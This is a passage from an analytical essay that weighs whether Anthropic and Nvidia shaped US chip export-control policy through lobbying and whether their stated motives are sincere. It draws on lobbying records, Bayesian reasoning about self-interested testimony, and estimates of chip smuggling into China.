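Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, directly measured one channel of influence, the written comments that federal agencies usually invite from the public when they plan a rule. Companies know more about AI than officials do, so they might use these comments to overwhelm an agency with technical material it cannot check. Legal scholars call this "information capture."

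To test the idea, the researchers collected comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, run by 10 agencies. Each was a proposed rule or a request for information to which the government later responded. They started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, mass mailings and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources that commenters cited, and checked its output against documents they had marked by hand. About 80% of the citations it identified were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those marked by hand.

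After adjusting for comment length, the researchers found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organisations produced over half of the self-citations. The researchers found "little support" for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

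This is useful evidence against one theory, but it has little bearing on chips. Congress exempted export-control rules from the usual duty to invite public comments, although the Commerce Department did invite them on the AI Diffusion Rule. The government restricted the H20 by writing to Nvidia, and Trump announced the H200 decision on social media. A company that wanted to influence either decision needed access to officials, and a well-referenced comment would have helped little.

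Even where agencies ask for comments, the effect of those comments is unclear. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

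### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic's requests on chips are specific enough to compare with what the government and Congress did next.

| What Anthropic wanted | When it asked | What happened | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | March 2025 | The government restricted it in April and reversed the decision in July | Congressional Research Service |
| Keep the AI Diffusion Rule and make it stricter | March–April 2025 | The government withdrew the rule in May | Congressional Research Service |
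| Pass the GAIN AI Act | 2025 | Negotiators dropped it in December | Spiegelstuff |
| Keep H200-class chips out of China | December 2025 | Trump approved sales six days later | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Widen controls on chipmaking equipment | December 2025 | A softened version is in the 2027 defence bill, which is not yet law | Shepardson and Freifeld |
| Control remote access to chips | December 2025 | A licence requirement is in the same bill | Shepardson and Freifeld |
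| Pass the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act | 2026 | Both are in the bill, in a form that still lets Commerce license the H200 | WBIW; Shepardson and Freifeld |
| End American chip sales to China | July 2026 | Commerce had approved more than 800,000 chips by November | Carter |

Anthropic has done badly with the executive branch. Its one success there lasted about three months, and it lost on the Diffusion Rule and the H200. It has done better in Congress, where it failed with the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but may get much of what it wants if the defence bill passes. A company with this record has not captured the Commerce Department on chips. It may still have had some influence, because policy could have been looser without its lobbying. The administration never allowed Blackwell sales to China, and nobody can say for certain whether it would have if Nvidia had faced no organised opposition.

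Lobbying spending does not explain the results. Anthropic's quickest success came in April 2025, just after a quarter when it spent only $360,000. Its spending then rose to an average of about $900,000 a quarter, but it lost on the H200 at the end of the year. Nvidia reported about $1.2 million a quarter in 2025, when it won most of its battles, and nearly the same amount, $1.25 million, in the second quarter of 2026, shortly before the Senate added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defence bill over the industry's objections. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggests that the government rewarded big spenders in 2025, partly by reversing the ban on chip sales to China, but it overlooks that Meta spent five times as much as Nvidia and does not sell AI chips to China.

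Companies also lobby more when the government threatens them, so high spending can be a result of policy as well as a cause. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026, when its lobbying spending reached a record, listed defence procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy." These were the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon over what the armed forces could do with Claude, so much of the spending was probably meant to defend the company.

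### Why a match does not prove influence

The H20 is the best case for Anthropic's influence, since the government restricted the chip 34 days after the company asked. To credit Anthropic with the result, one needs to know how likely the restriction was without its letter. Call that probability $p_0$, and call the probability with the letter $p_1$. If the letter could only help, the chance that it made the difference, given that the restriction happened, is

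$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If there was a 40% chance that officials would restrict the H20 without the letter, and the letter raised it to 50%, then the letter caused the restriction in only one in five of the cases where officials imposed it, even though the outcome matches the request exactly. If the letter raised the chance from 5% to 50%, it caused the restriction in nine out of ten of those cases.

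Nobody can observe $p_0$, but there are reasons to think it was fairly high. The Commerce Department had already restricted Nvidia's earlier chips for China, and it may have wanted the H20 as leverage in trade talks. The trade talks also weaken the case that Nvidia's meeting with Trump caused the July reversal.

Companies also consider what they can get when deciding what to ask for. A lobbyist who hears that officials are considering a restriction will advise the client to ask for it, so the policy can match the request even if the request changed nothing. Several groups also usually ask for the same thing. The Institute for Progress, members of Congress and former officials all wanted tighter chip controls, so even if outside pressure caused a decision, Anthropic might deserve only a little of the credit.

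Tran and colleagues cite computer-assisted studies of public comments that found, at best, weak links between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain. Those studies cover hundreds of requests, while the scorecard covers eight.

### When Commerce restricted Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 a Commerce Department export control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. The models returned on 1 July. According to Baeza Garcia, the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards.

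Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the government's side in October. He said officials had discovered that one of Anthropic's models was jailbroken, meaning that someone had found a way around its safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to pull it back. He said the company was under export controls within two hours. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael also agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

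In *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment wrote that Anthropic had spent months lobbying for controls on Nvidia's chips, then complained when the government controlled its own models. He quoted a Trump administration official who called the company "politically naive" for warning that its product might destroy the world and expecting the government not to intervene.

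Anthropic's positions were more consistent than Decker suggests. It had asked for rules about what China could buy and, in March 2025, for export controls on the trained parameters of some powerful models. A company can want those rules and still object to an emergency order against its own products. But Decker is right that Anthropic had argued for giving the Commerce Department more power, and that the department then used its power against Anthropic. Those who agree with an export control benefit from the department's ability to impose it quickly and with little explanation.

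Decker also accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture scheme," but a politically naive company would have difficulty controlling its regulator. The June episode could at most be a failed attempt at capture. The Commerce Department, one of the offices Anthropic's lobbyists visited that quarter, took the company's best products off the market. OpenAI also faced government delays in releasing its next model, so the same change in policy hurt at least one competitor.

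Relations later improved. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*).

### The Rubio memo

The Nvidia scandal of November 2026 led to a new claim about Anthropic's influence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had written a memo alleging that an executive with ties to Jensen Huang was a Chinese spy. Some commentators pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied the National Security Council, on which Rubio sits, and suggested that the company was involved in the memo.

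The theory gives Anthropic a motive, and the timing roughly fits. Huang was the most effective opponent of the chip controls that Anthropic wanted, and his troubles helped the bills through Congress. Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) reports that Rubio circulated the memo within the administration in May 2026. Anthropic's disclosure for April to June includes contacts with White House officials, and the National Security Council is part of the White House.

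But the disclosure covers three months, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's lobbyists spoke to anyone before Rubio wrote the memo. It does not name Rubio or his staff. The subjects Axios lists from it include export controls but nothing about Huang. Anthropic also had other urgent business with security officials that year. It was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court, and the June controls on its models had forced it into hurried negotiations with the administration. Some lobbying of the White House in that quarter was therefore to be expected.

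Press accounts of the memo's origin describe no company involvement. Jacobin cites a *Washington Post* report that Rubio personally turned more ambiguous CIA intelligence into a forceful accusation, and Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) also describes the memo as stronger than the CIA's findings. The accusation remains unproven. US intelligence agencies are not sure it is true, and Trump, Vice President J. D. Vance and Attorney General Todd Blanche have said publicly that they do not know whether it is.

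Jacobin calls the scandal a gift to Nvidia's critics and to other AI companies, but says it is too early to know what happened. Benefiting from an event is not evidence of having caused it, and Google and OpenAI also stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors. Nobody has established a link between Anthropic and the memo. To establish one, an investigator would need a document or witness showing that someone at Anthropic discussed Huang with the officials who prepared the memo.

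## Whether sincere belief can be told from self-interest

Lobbying filings show what Anthropic and Nvidia asked for, but not whether either company believed the reasons it gave. Several analysts think a company can believe its own argument and also profit from it, and that a sincere company can still be wrong. They reject the choice critics often present, in which Dario Amodei either fears Chinese AI or wants to protect the price of Claude.

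### Bootleggers, Baptists and companies that are both

Bruce Yandle developed his theory of bootleggers and Baptists because companies' attitudes to regulation surprised him. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome help against expensive rules. But in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that industry representatives did not always oppose such rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

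Yandle's explanation was a coalition like the one between Baptists and bootleggers that backs Sunday closing laws. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers, whose legal competitors have to close for the day, have money to offer. The Baptists and bootleggers never need to meet. Officials are content because a blanket closing law is easy to administer. Yandle thought the pattern was very old, and mentioned the London weavers who got a clause into Magna Carta that made all English cloth conform to London's dimensions.

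The theory explains why a rule passes but doesn't show whether the rule is good. Sunday closing laws might have reduced drunkenness while enriching bootleggers. Yandle called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

Susan Dudley, an economist who worked on regulation under several presidents, observed in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the winning moral arguments vary a great deal from one administration to the next. A company that wants something from government therefore has reason to change its public argument when the president changes. Anthropic's talk of American dominance under Trump and Nvidia's talk of American jobs are examples, and such language is poor evidence of what either company believes.

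In Yandle's story the believers and the profiteers are different people. Sleepy argues that Anthropic is both, and that it will not stop campaigning against Nvidia because its faith gives it moral standing and its business gives it a lasting motive. Another Chinese commentary, *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), complains that Amodei's principles keep coinciding with his company's competitive interests and his own wealth. At the offer price in November 2026, his shares were worth about $19.7 billion.

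Nvidia, too, can make a public-interest case for a policy it profits from. According to the newsletter article *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic*, Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance that argues against regulating open-weight models and presents their release as good for safety. Cheap open models also increase demand for the chips Nvidia sells.

A company moved by both sincere belief and self-interest is harder to judge than Yandle's coalition, where the two motives belong to separate groups. If the bootleggers went out of business, observers could see whether the Baptists still wanted the law. Amodei may have both motives for the same decision, and he may not know how much each one influences him.

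### Sincere and still unreliable

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, treats Anthropic's view of China mainly as a poorly supported belief. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the company's paper *2028*, he compares it with the evangelical Christianity he once practised. He sees the same unquestioned doctrines, claims to special knowledge and unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. These criticisms fit sincere belief better than cynicism, although Ding also says that Anthropic deploys a sense of emergency "for its own purposes."

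Ding's most important objection is that AI may spread more slowly than Anthropic expects. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and says that armed forces could deploy new capabilities within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to alter the balance of power, an early lead is worth less, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls matter more, above all the risk that China builds a chip industry that needs nothing from America.

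Ding also doubts that China would make better use of equally good models, because Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors to a race reduces the danger under some conditions.

Ding jokes that transformative AI is always two years away, but Amodei's earlier forecast was 2026 or 2027, so the date has slipped by only a year or two. Ding says little about the possibility that AI will speed up its own development and adoption. His main evidence is an OpenAI project in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. One three-person project is a small basis for predicting how quickly an army will adapt. His historical evidence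 is much stronger, and Anthropic's paper should have addressed it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's draft bill, applies what he calls "bounded distrust" to Jensen Huang, which means working out which kinds of falsehood a speaker avoids and relying on the speaker only that far. After Huang's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Mowshowitz wrote that Huang makes self-serving arguments and frames them aggressively, but mostly avoids factual claims that someone could prove false, though he thought a few of Huang's statements came close. By this rule, a listener can accept Huang's figure for the H20 write-off, which Nvidia also had to report to its shareholders, but should give little weight to his opinion that sales to China are good for America.

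Mowshowitz thinks Huang really doesn't expect superintelligence and sees Nvidia as an ordinary hardware business that is growing extremely fast. So both chief executives may be sincere, and may disagree about chips because they disagree about what the chips will produce. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, which makes his support for the controls more credible, but he shares Anthropic's expectations about AI, so he is not neutral.

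He also infers that if Huang's arguments for selling to China are weak, better ones may not exist, since Huang has every reason to find the best ones. But Huang also has reason to avoid arguments that would hurt his sales. Ding's point about slow adoption is a better reason to doubt the controls than most of what Huang told Patel, but Huang can hardly tell the customers who buy his AI chips that AI may take decades to matter.

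### How much a company's support proves

A company's support for a policy is evidence only if the company would have been less likely to support a bad one. Suppose that a policy has an even chance of being good. A company that profits either way would back it with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.8 if it is bad. After the company announces its support, the probability that the policy is good is

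$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The announcement has moved a 50% belief to 53%, which is almost nothing. Now suppose that another company would lose money under the policy. It would back a good policy with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability only 0.1. If it does announce its support, the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

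Lawyers and historians value a statement against interest, which is one that loses the speaker money or favour. A company that would lose business under chip export controls is less likely to speak up for them, but its support is much stronger evidence than support from a company that would gain.

Silence can also be evidence. The company that profits either way stays silent with probability 0.1 if the policy is good and 0.2 if it is bad, so its silence would lower the belief that the policy is good from 50% to 33%. By the same reasoning, Google's and OpenAI's reluctance to campaign for chip controls counts against the controls, but only slightly, because both companies have other reasons to keep quiet, such as Google's cloud business and OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia.

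The numbers are invented, and a hidden benefit can spoil the calculation. If the second company secretly gains from the policy and would back a bad version with probability 0.4, its support raises the belief only to 60%. So it matters whether an apparent sacrifice is a real one. Four questions help to judge a company's position:

1. Does the position cost the company anything?
2. Did the company hold it before it had an interest in it?
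3. Do the details of its proposals follow from its public argument?
4. Do people with no stake agree?

### What the positions cost

Supporting chip controls costs Anthropic little, so defenders of its sincerity point to its refusal, since September 2025, to serve majority Chinese-owned companies. TRT World quoted a description of this policy as the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

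Anthropic has given two estimates of what it lost. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Five months later, Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) put the loss at "several hundred million dollars." Neither statement gives the period covered, and both figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if the loss looks large.

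If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. That is a real sacrifice, though a company growing so fast could bear it easily. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so $300 million was about two weeks' growth. But the lost business might also have grown. At the same 6.5% share, it would have been worth about $2.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion.

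Two facts also suggest that the true cost was lower. Anthropic had told the Commerce Department earlier in 2025 that it was short of computing power, and a lab in that position can sell other customers the capacity that a Chinese-owned customer would have used. Refusing these customers may also have protected Anthropic's own business. Alongside its security reasons, the company's announcement warned that they could distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in America and allied countries.

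Amodei describes the refusal as against Anthropic's "short-term interest," but a short-term loss can benefit a company later, as his dispute with the Pentagon shows. In February 2026 the Department of War insisted on contracts that allowed any lawful use of Claude. Amodei refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, although the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that defence officials thought he was signalling virtue to his own employees and to engineers at rival companies. Semafor later reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation with the engineers it wanted to hire.

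The officials were hardly impartial. The designation lost Anthropic government business and led to a court case, and a company that only wanted to impress engineers could have found a cheaper way. But a company may accept losses now out of principle or because it expects to gain later, and an outsider can't tell which from its behaviour.

Anthropic has also made small sacrifices for its position on chips. It left its trade association, as Curi reported, and has harshly criticized Nvidia, a major investor. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei compared letting Nvidia sell to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Nvidia still bought shares in Anthropic's November offering, so the remark does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much.

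A stronger candidate is Amodei's request in September 2026 that the whole AI industry, including Anthropic, slow down. He made it two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when investors wanted to hear about growth. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, as Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's ‘Blip 3.0’*. But a slowdown that binds everyone hurts the leading company less than its pursuers, and a company gives up little by requesting one until somebody enforces it. Washington did not take up the proposal.

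Huang had rejected a slowdown two days earlier. That position also helps Nvidia sell more chips, as does nearly everything he says about exports. He comes closest to a costly concession when he says that America should get the most advanced chips first, but the government already kept Blackwell chips out of China, so Nvidia lost nothing by his saying it. Anthropic has a better record than Nvidia of accepting financial losses, but the decisions that cost it money mostly show that it distrusts Beijing. They are weaker evidence that it would support the chip bills before Congress if those bills hurt its business.

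### Whether the belief came before the interest

Amodei may have wanted chip controls before his company had anything to sell. Sleepy says that, according to Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark wrote a memo in 2021 that recommended restricting exports of Nvidia's chips to China, and gave it to Ben Buchanan, who was then joining the Biden White House. Sleepy is hostile to Anthropic and the account is second-hand, so it should carry limited weight without confirmation from the book or the people involved.

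If the account of the 2021 memo is accurate, it is some evidence that Anthropic's belief is sincere. The company raised its first $124 million in May of that year, and its revenue was still only $41 million in 2023. The Chinese open-weight models that now undercut Claude did not exist in 2021, so the memo cannot have been an attempt to protect Claude's prices from DeepSeek.

Even early advocacy of chip controls could have been an investment in a future advantage, because Amodei and Clark understood earlier than almost anyone that chips would be scarce and valuable. While at OpenAI, Amodei helped calculate that the computing power used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, and he co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that models improve predictably with compute. In April 2020, Clark and 58 others signed a paper that recommended security features in AI chips.

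A founder's financial interest in export controls and belief in them may have a common cause. Someone convinced that computing power will decide the future has a reason both to start an AI lab and to worry about who else gets the chips. If the lab then makes the founder rich, the match between the founder's beliefs and financial interest is little evidence of which produced which.

The memo would help Anthropic's critics on a different question, because it would mean that the company's founders had advised Buchanan, one of the main designers of the chip controls, more than a year before the government issued them. But he could have got the idea elsewhere. In March 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended keeping China two generations behind in chips and denying most licences for advanced chipmaking equipment.

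Nvidia cannot pass this test, however honest Huang is, because it was already selling to China when the controls arrived. Its interest therefore came before any opinion it could have had about them. Huang evidently believes his theory that developers follow the most widely used platform. He held it before the controls existed, and he bet his company on it by building CUDA. But he developed the theory to sell chips, so it may not be a good guide to national security.

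### Whether the proposals follow from the argument

A company that uses a public reason as cover will tend to ask for things the reason does not require. Yandle warned that a carefully constructed regulation can suppress competition while appearing only to serve the public. The details of a company's proposal are therefore the place to look for self-interest.

Many of Anthropic's requests follow from its security argument even where they don't increase its profits. Controls on remote access to chips would burden Google and Amazon, its largest outside shareholders. Most tellingly, Amodei refused to back a ban on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, though he admitted that a ban would protect American labs. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026) reports that he opposed chip sales to China instead. Stopping those sales could weaken only later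 models.

Other parts of Anthropic's position fit a security argument less well. Anthropic hopes that Chinese companies will stop competing for customers around the world, which a security argument does not require. Ding also points out that Anthropic says it wants to cooperate with China on AI safety, but tighter chip controls make cooperation harder. They could also lead China to refuse chips that help governments verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be justified, but criticizes Anthropic for not acknowledging the tradeoff.

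Nvidia wants to sell China better chips than its argument requires. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang persuaded Trump to release the H20 by arguing that China should depend on American chips. To achieve that, Nvidia would only need to offer Chinese buyers a chip slightly better than Huawei's best. In *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Hashim accepts that there are good arguments for selling chips no better than Huawei's, but argues that Huang's case for selling Nvidia's best chips requires him to deny what they would let China do.

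Huang could reply that a chip barely better than Huawei's won't keep customers for long, because Huawei will improve. That would justify allowing a somewhat faster chip and raising the limit over time, but not letting the seller set the limit, since its revenue grows with every increase. On this test, both companies ask for more than their public arguments support, and Nvidia's extra demands match its sales interests more closely.

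### Who agrees without a stake

Many researchers and former officials who do not work for an AI lab also support chip controls. If they reached that view independently, their agreement should count for more than anything Anthropic says about itself. But many of them share funders, employers and colleagues with Anthropic, so their views may not be independent.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between 2019 and 2021, the foundation gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and supplied almost all of the center's budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's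 first funding round. His stake had grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

People moved between these organisations as well:

| Person | Think tank or funder | Government | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET; later head of RAND | White House, 2021–2022 | One of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | Washington Examiner; Sleepy |
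| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House, where he helped to design the chip controls | Later an adviser | Washington Examiner; Sleepy |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | National Security Council | Head of national security policy | Sleepy |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | – | Director in 2023 | Sleepy |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | – | Trustee since June 2025 | Sleepy |

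The trust helps to choose Anthropic's directors. In the month Fontaine joined the trust, CNAS published a report on chip smuggling that recommended location checks on chips and $313 million more for BIS. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, had also co-written the Institute for Progress's influential analysis of the H20. A senator who read both reports and Anthropic's submission might have thought that three separate organisations had reached the same conclusion.

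In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused large AI companies of using such ties to influence the Biden administration "from the inside." Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same hiring law. The newspaper noted that donors often pay people who already agree with them.

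The dates support that last point. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, and a CSET researcher recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so nobody can have funded that research to help it. Chhabra also argued that America should keep its advantage in chipmaking when he discussed his time in government in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Anthropic seems to have hired him for a view he already held.

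Honest experts can still be poor witnesses if they all rely on the same assumptions. Take ten experts who are each one and a half times as likely to support a good policy as a bad one. If they judge independently, their unanimous support raises a 50% belief to

$$\frac{1.5^{10}}{1.5^{10} + 1} \approx 0.98$$

If all ten experts took their view from the same small circle, their agreement is little more evidence than one expert's opinion, and the belief rises only to 60%. Expert support for chip controls falls somewhere between that case and full independence. The think tanks have done their own work on smuggling and chip performance, but many share the premise that powerful AI will arrive soon.

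Funding can also affect who takes part in the debate. Ding expected *2028* to provoke more argument than it did. He says that many people qualified to criticise it either work for Anthropic, as several former Biden officials do, or hope to work there. An expert who might apply for a job there next year can choose to write about something else, so this can happen without anyone suppressing an opinion.

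Support from outside the circle therefore deserves extra weight. The influence of a few think tanks can hardly explain the House Foreign Affairs Committee's near-unanimous vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act. But the committee's members also benefit from supporting it, because voters reward politicians who look tough on China.

Nvidia has some disinterested support too. Ding shares Huang's worry that the controls will speed up China's own chip industry. Others accept Anthropic's concern about AI but reject its policy on China. The journalist Alex Shultz thinks Amodei is better than his rivals on regulation and safety, but accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). The disinterested experts are divided, which is a reason to be less confident than either company claims to be.

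### When a speaker's motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If Anthropic says that the H20's fast memory makes it good at running models, an engineer can test this by measuring the chip, and the result would be the same even if Amodei cared only about money. Huang argues that Chinese developers will write software for Huawei if they cannot buy from Nvidia, and anyone with evidence about what those developers do can test that too.

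Motive matters more when listeners cannot check a claim themselves. Anthropic counted the fraudulent accounts that Chinese labs used to copy Claude, but outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Nvidia says that foreign sales never leave American customers short of chips, but only Nvidia can see its full order book. Both companies profit if people believe them. Listeners can reasonably discount such claims until an auditor or investigator has examined the records.

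The same caution applies to evidence that a company selects. The selection can mislead even when each item is accurate, as with the fake baby bump that Anthropic cited as an example of chip smuggling. A legislator who has no time to look for the missing evidence should discount the company's evidence more heavily than a specialist who already knows what is missing.

Discounting has a limit, though. In the first example above, the self-interested company's support still slightly strengthened the belief. Treating Anthropic's profit as proof that the controls are bad is the opposite error from trusting Anthropic completely.

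A company's support should make people more suspicious of a policy only when the company gains more from a bad version than from a good one. Suppose a company would back a sound law with probability 0.5 and a flawed one with probability 0.9, because it profits from the flaw. Someone who thought the law had a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to 36% after learning that the company supports it. A law on testing AI models could fit this pattern if the large closed labs wrote tests that open-weight models were bound to fail. So could a chip licensing rule if Nvidia chose the performance limit. In both cases a critic can find the flaw by reading the rule, without guessing what Amodei or Huang believes.

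## Whether each side's factual claims hold up

Whether export controls serve the public depends partly on how many chips smugglers get into China, how many China can make, and how much a shortage slows its labs. Nvidia was wrong about smuggling. Anthropic is right that Chinese chip production is still small, but that doesn't answer Jensen Huang's warning about its growth. The effect of the shortage on Chinese models is much harder to establish.

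### How many chips smugglers move

In 2025 Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang and Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. Huang first publicly acknowledged the smuggling on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, to his regret, that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

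Huang had begun to change his position two days earlier, in a closed interview with two House committees. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Nvidia's Singaporean customer Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had gone to China (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Mollman reported that when Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted Huang with his earlier denials, he answered that "it was not a lie," because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

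NPR reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. If so, he knew the customer was under suspicion when Nvidia mocked Anthropic's stories in the spring of 2025. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he learned only in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips.

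Huang's House testimony does little to settle the matter. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), lists why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed among the things he did not know or recall. Two days later, he told senators that Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia's inspectors to look at some of its boxes.

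Nvidia's best defence is that the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia says the Commerce Department never sent it an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed anyway in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators had asked for its sales records. Huang also pointed out that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres. This may excuse Nvidia for not knowing where its chips went, but if it didn't know, it had no basis for denying that smugglers had them.

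The court cases are stronger evidence than Huang's recollections. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

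Reporters have also traced individual servers. Chinese companies had pledged servers as collateral for loans and registered the serial numbers with China's central bank. The *New York Times* compared those numbers with records on the manufacturers' websites and found nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips at companies linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and her family, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwell chips. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold about 3,200 chips in total.

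Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though nobody has counted the total. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, so a Blackwell chip counts as more than one. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch started by adding up the publicly reported cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nine tenths of these, and both cases leave room for doubt. The Super Micro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 or more chips that the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. The other 50,000 are missing, which does not prove that they are in China. Epoch reduced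 the total for such doubts and then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

$$\text{total smuggled} = \frac{\text{reported chips that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}$$

Suppose that 130,000 of the reported H100-equivalents really arrived. Epoch's middle assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which would put the total at 520,000. If only a tenth is detected, the total is 1.3 million, and if four fifths is detected, it is about 160,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can measure and which Epoch based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

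Grunewald and Fist (2025) had earlier reached a similar result in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. They found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips and used press reports of individual deals, including one for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. CNAS, one of the think tanks with ties to Anthropic, published the paper, and Open Philanthropy funded the work.

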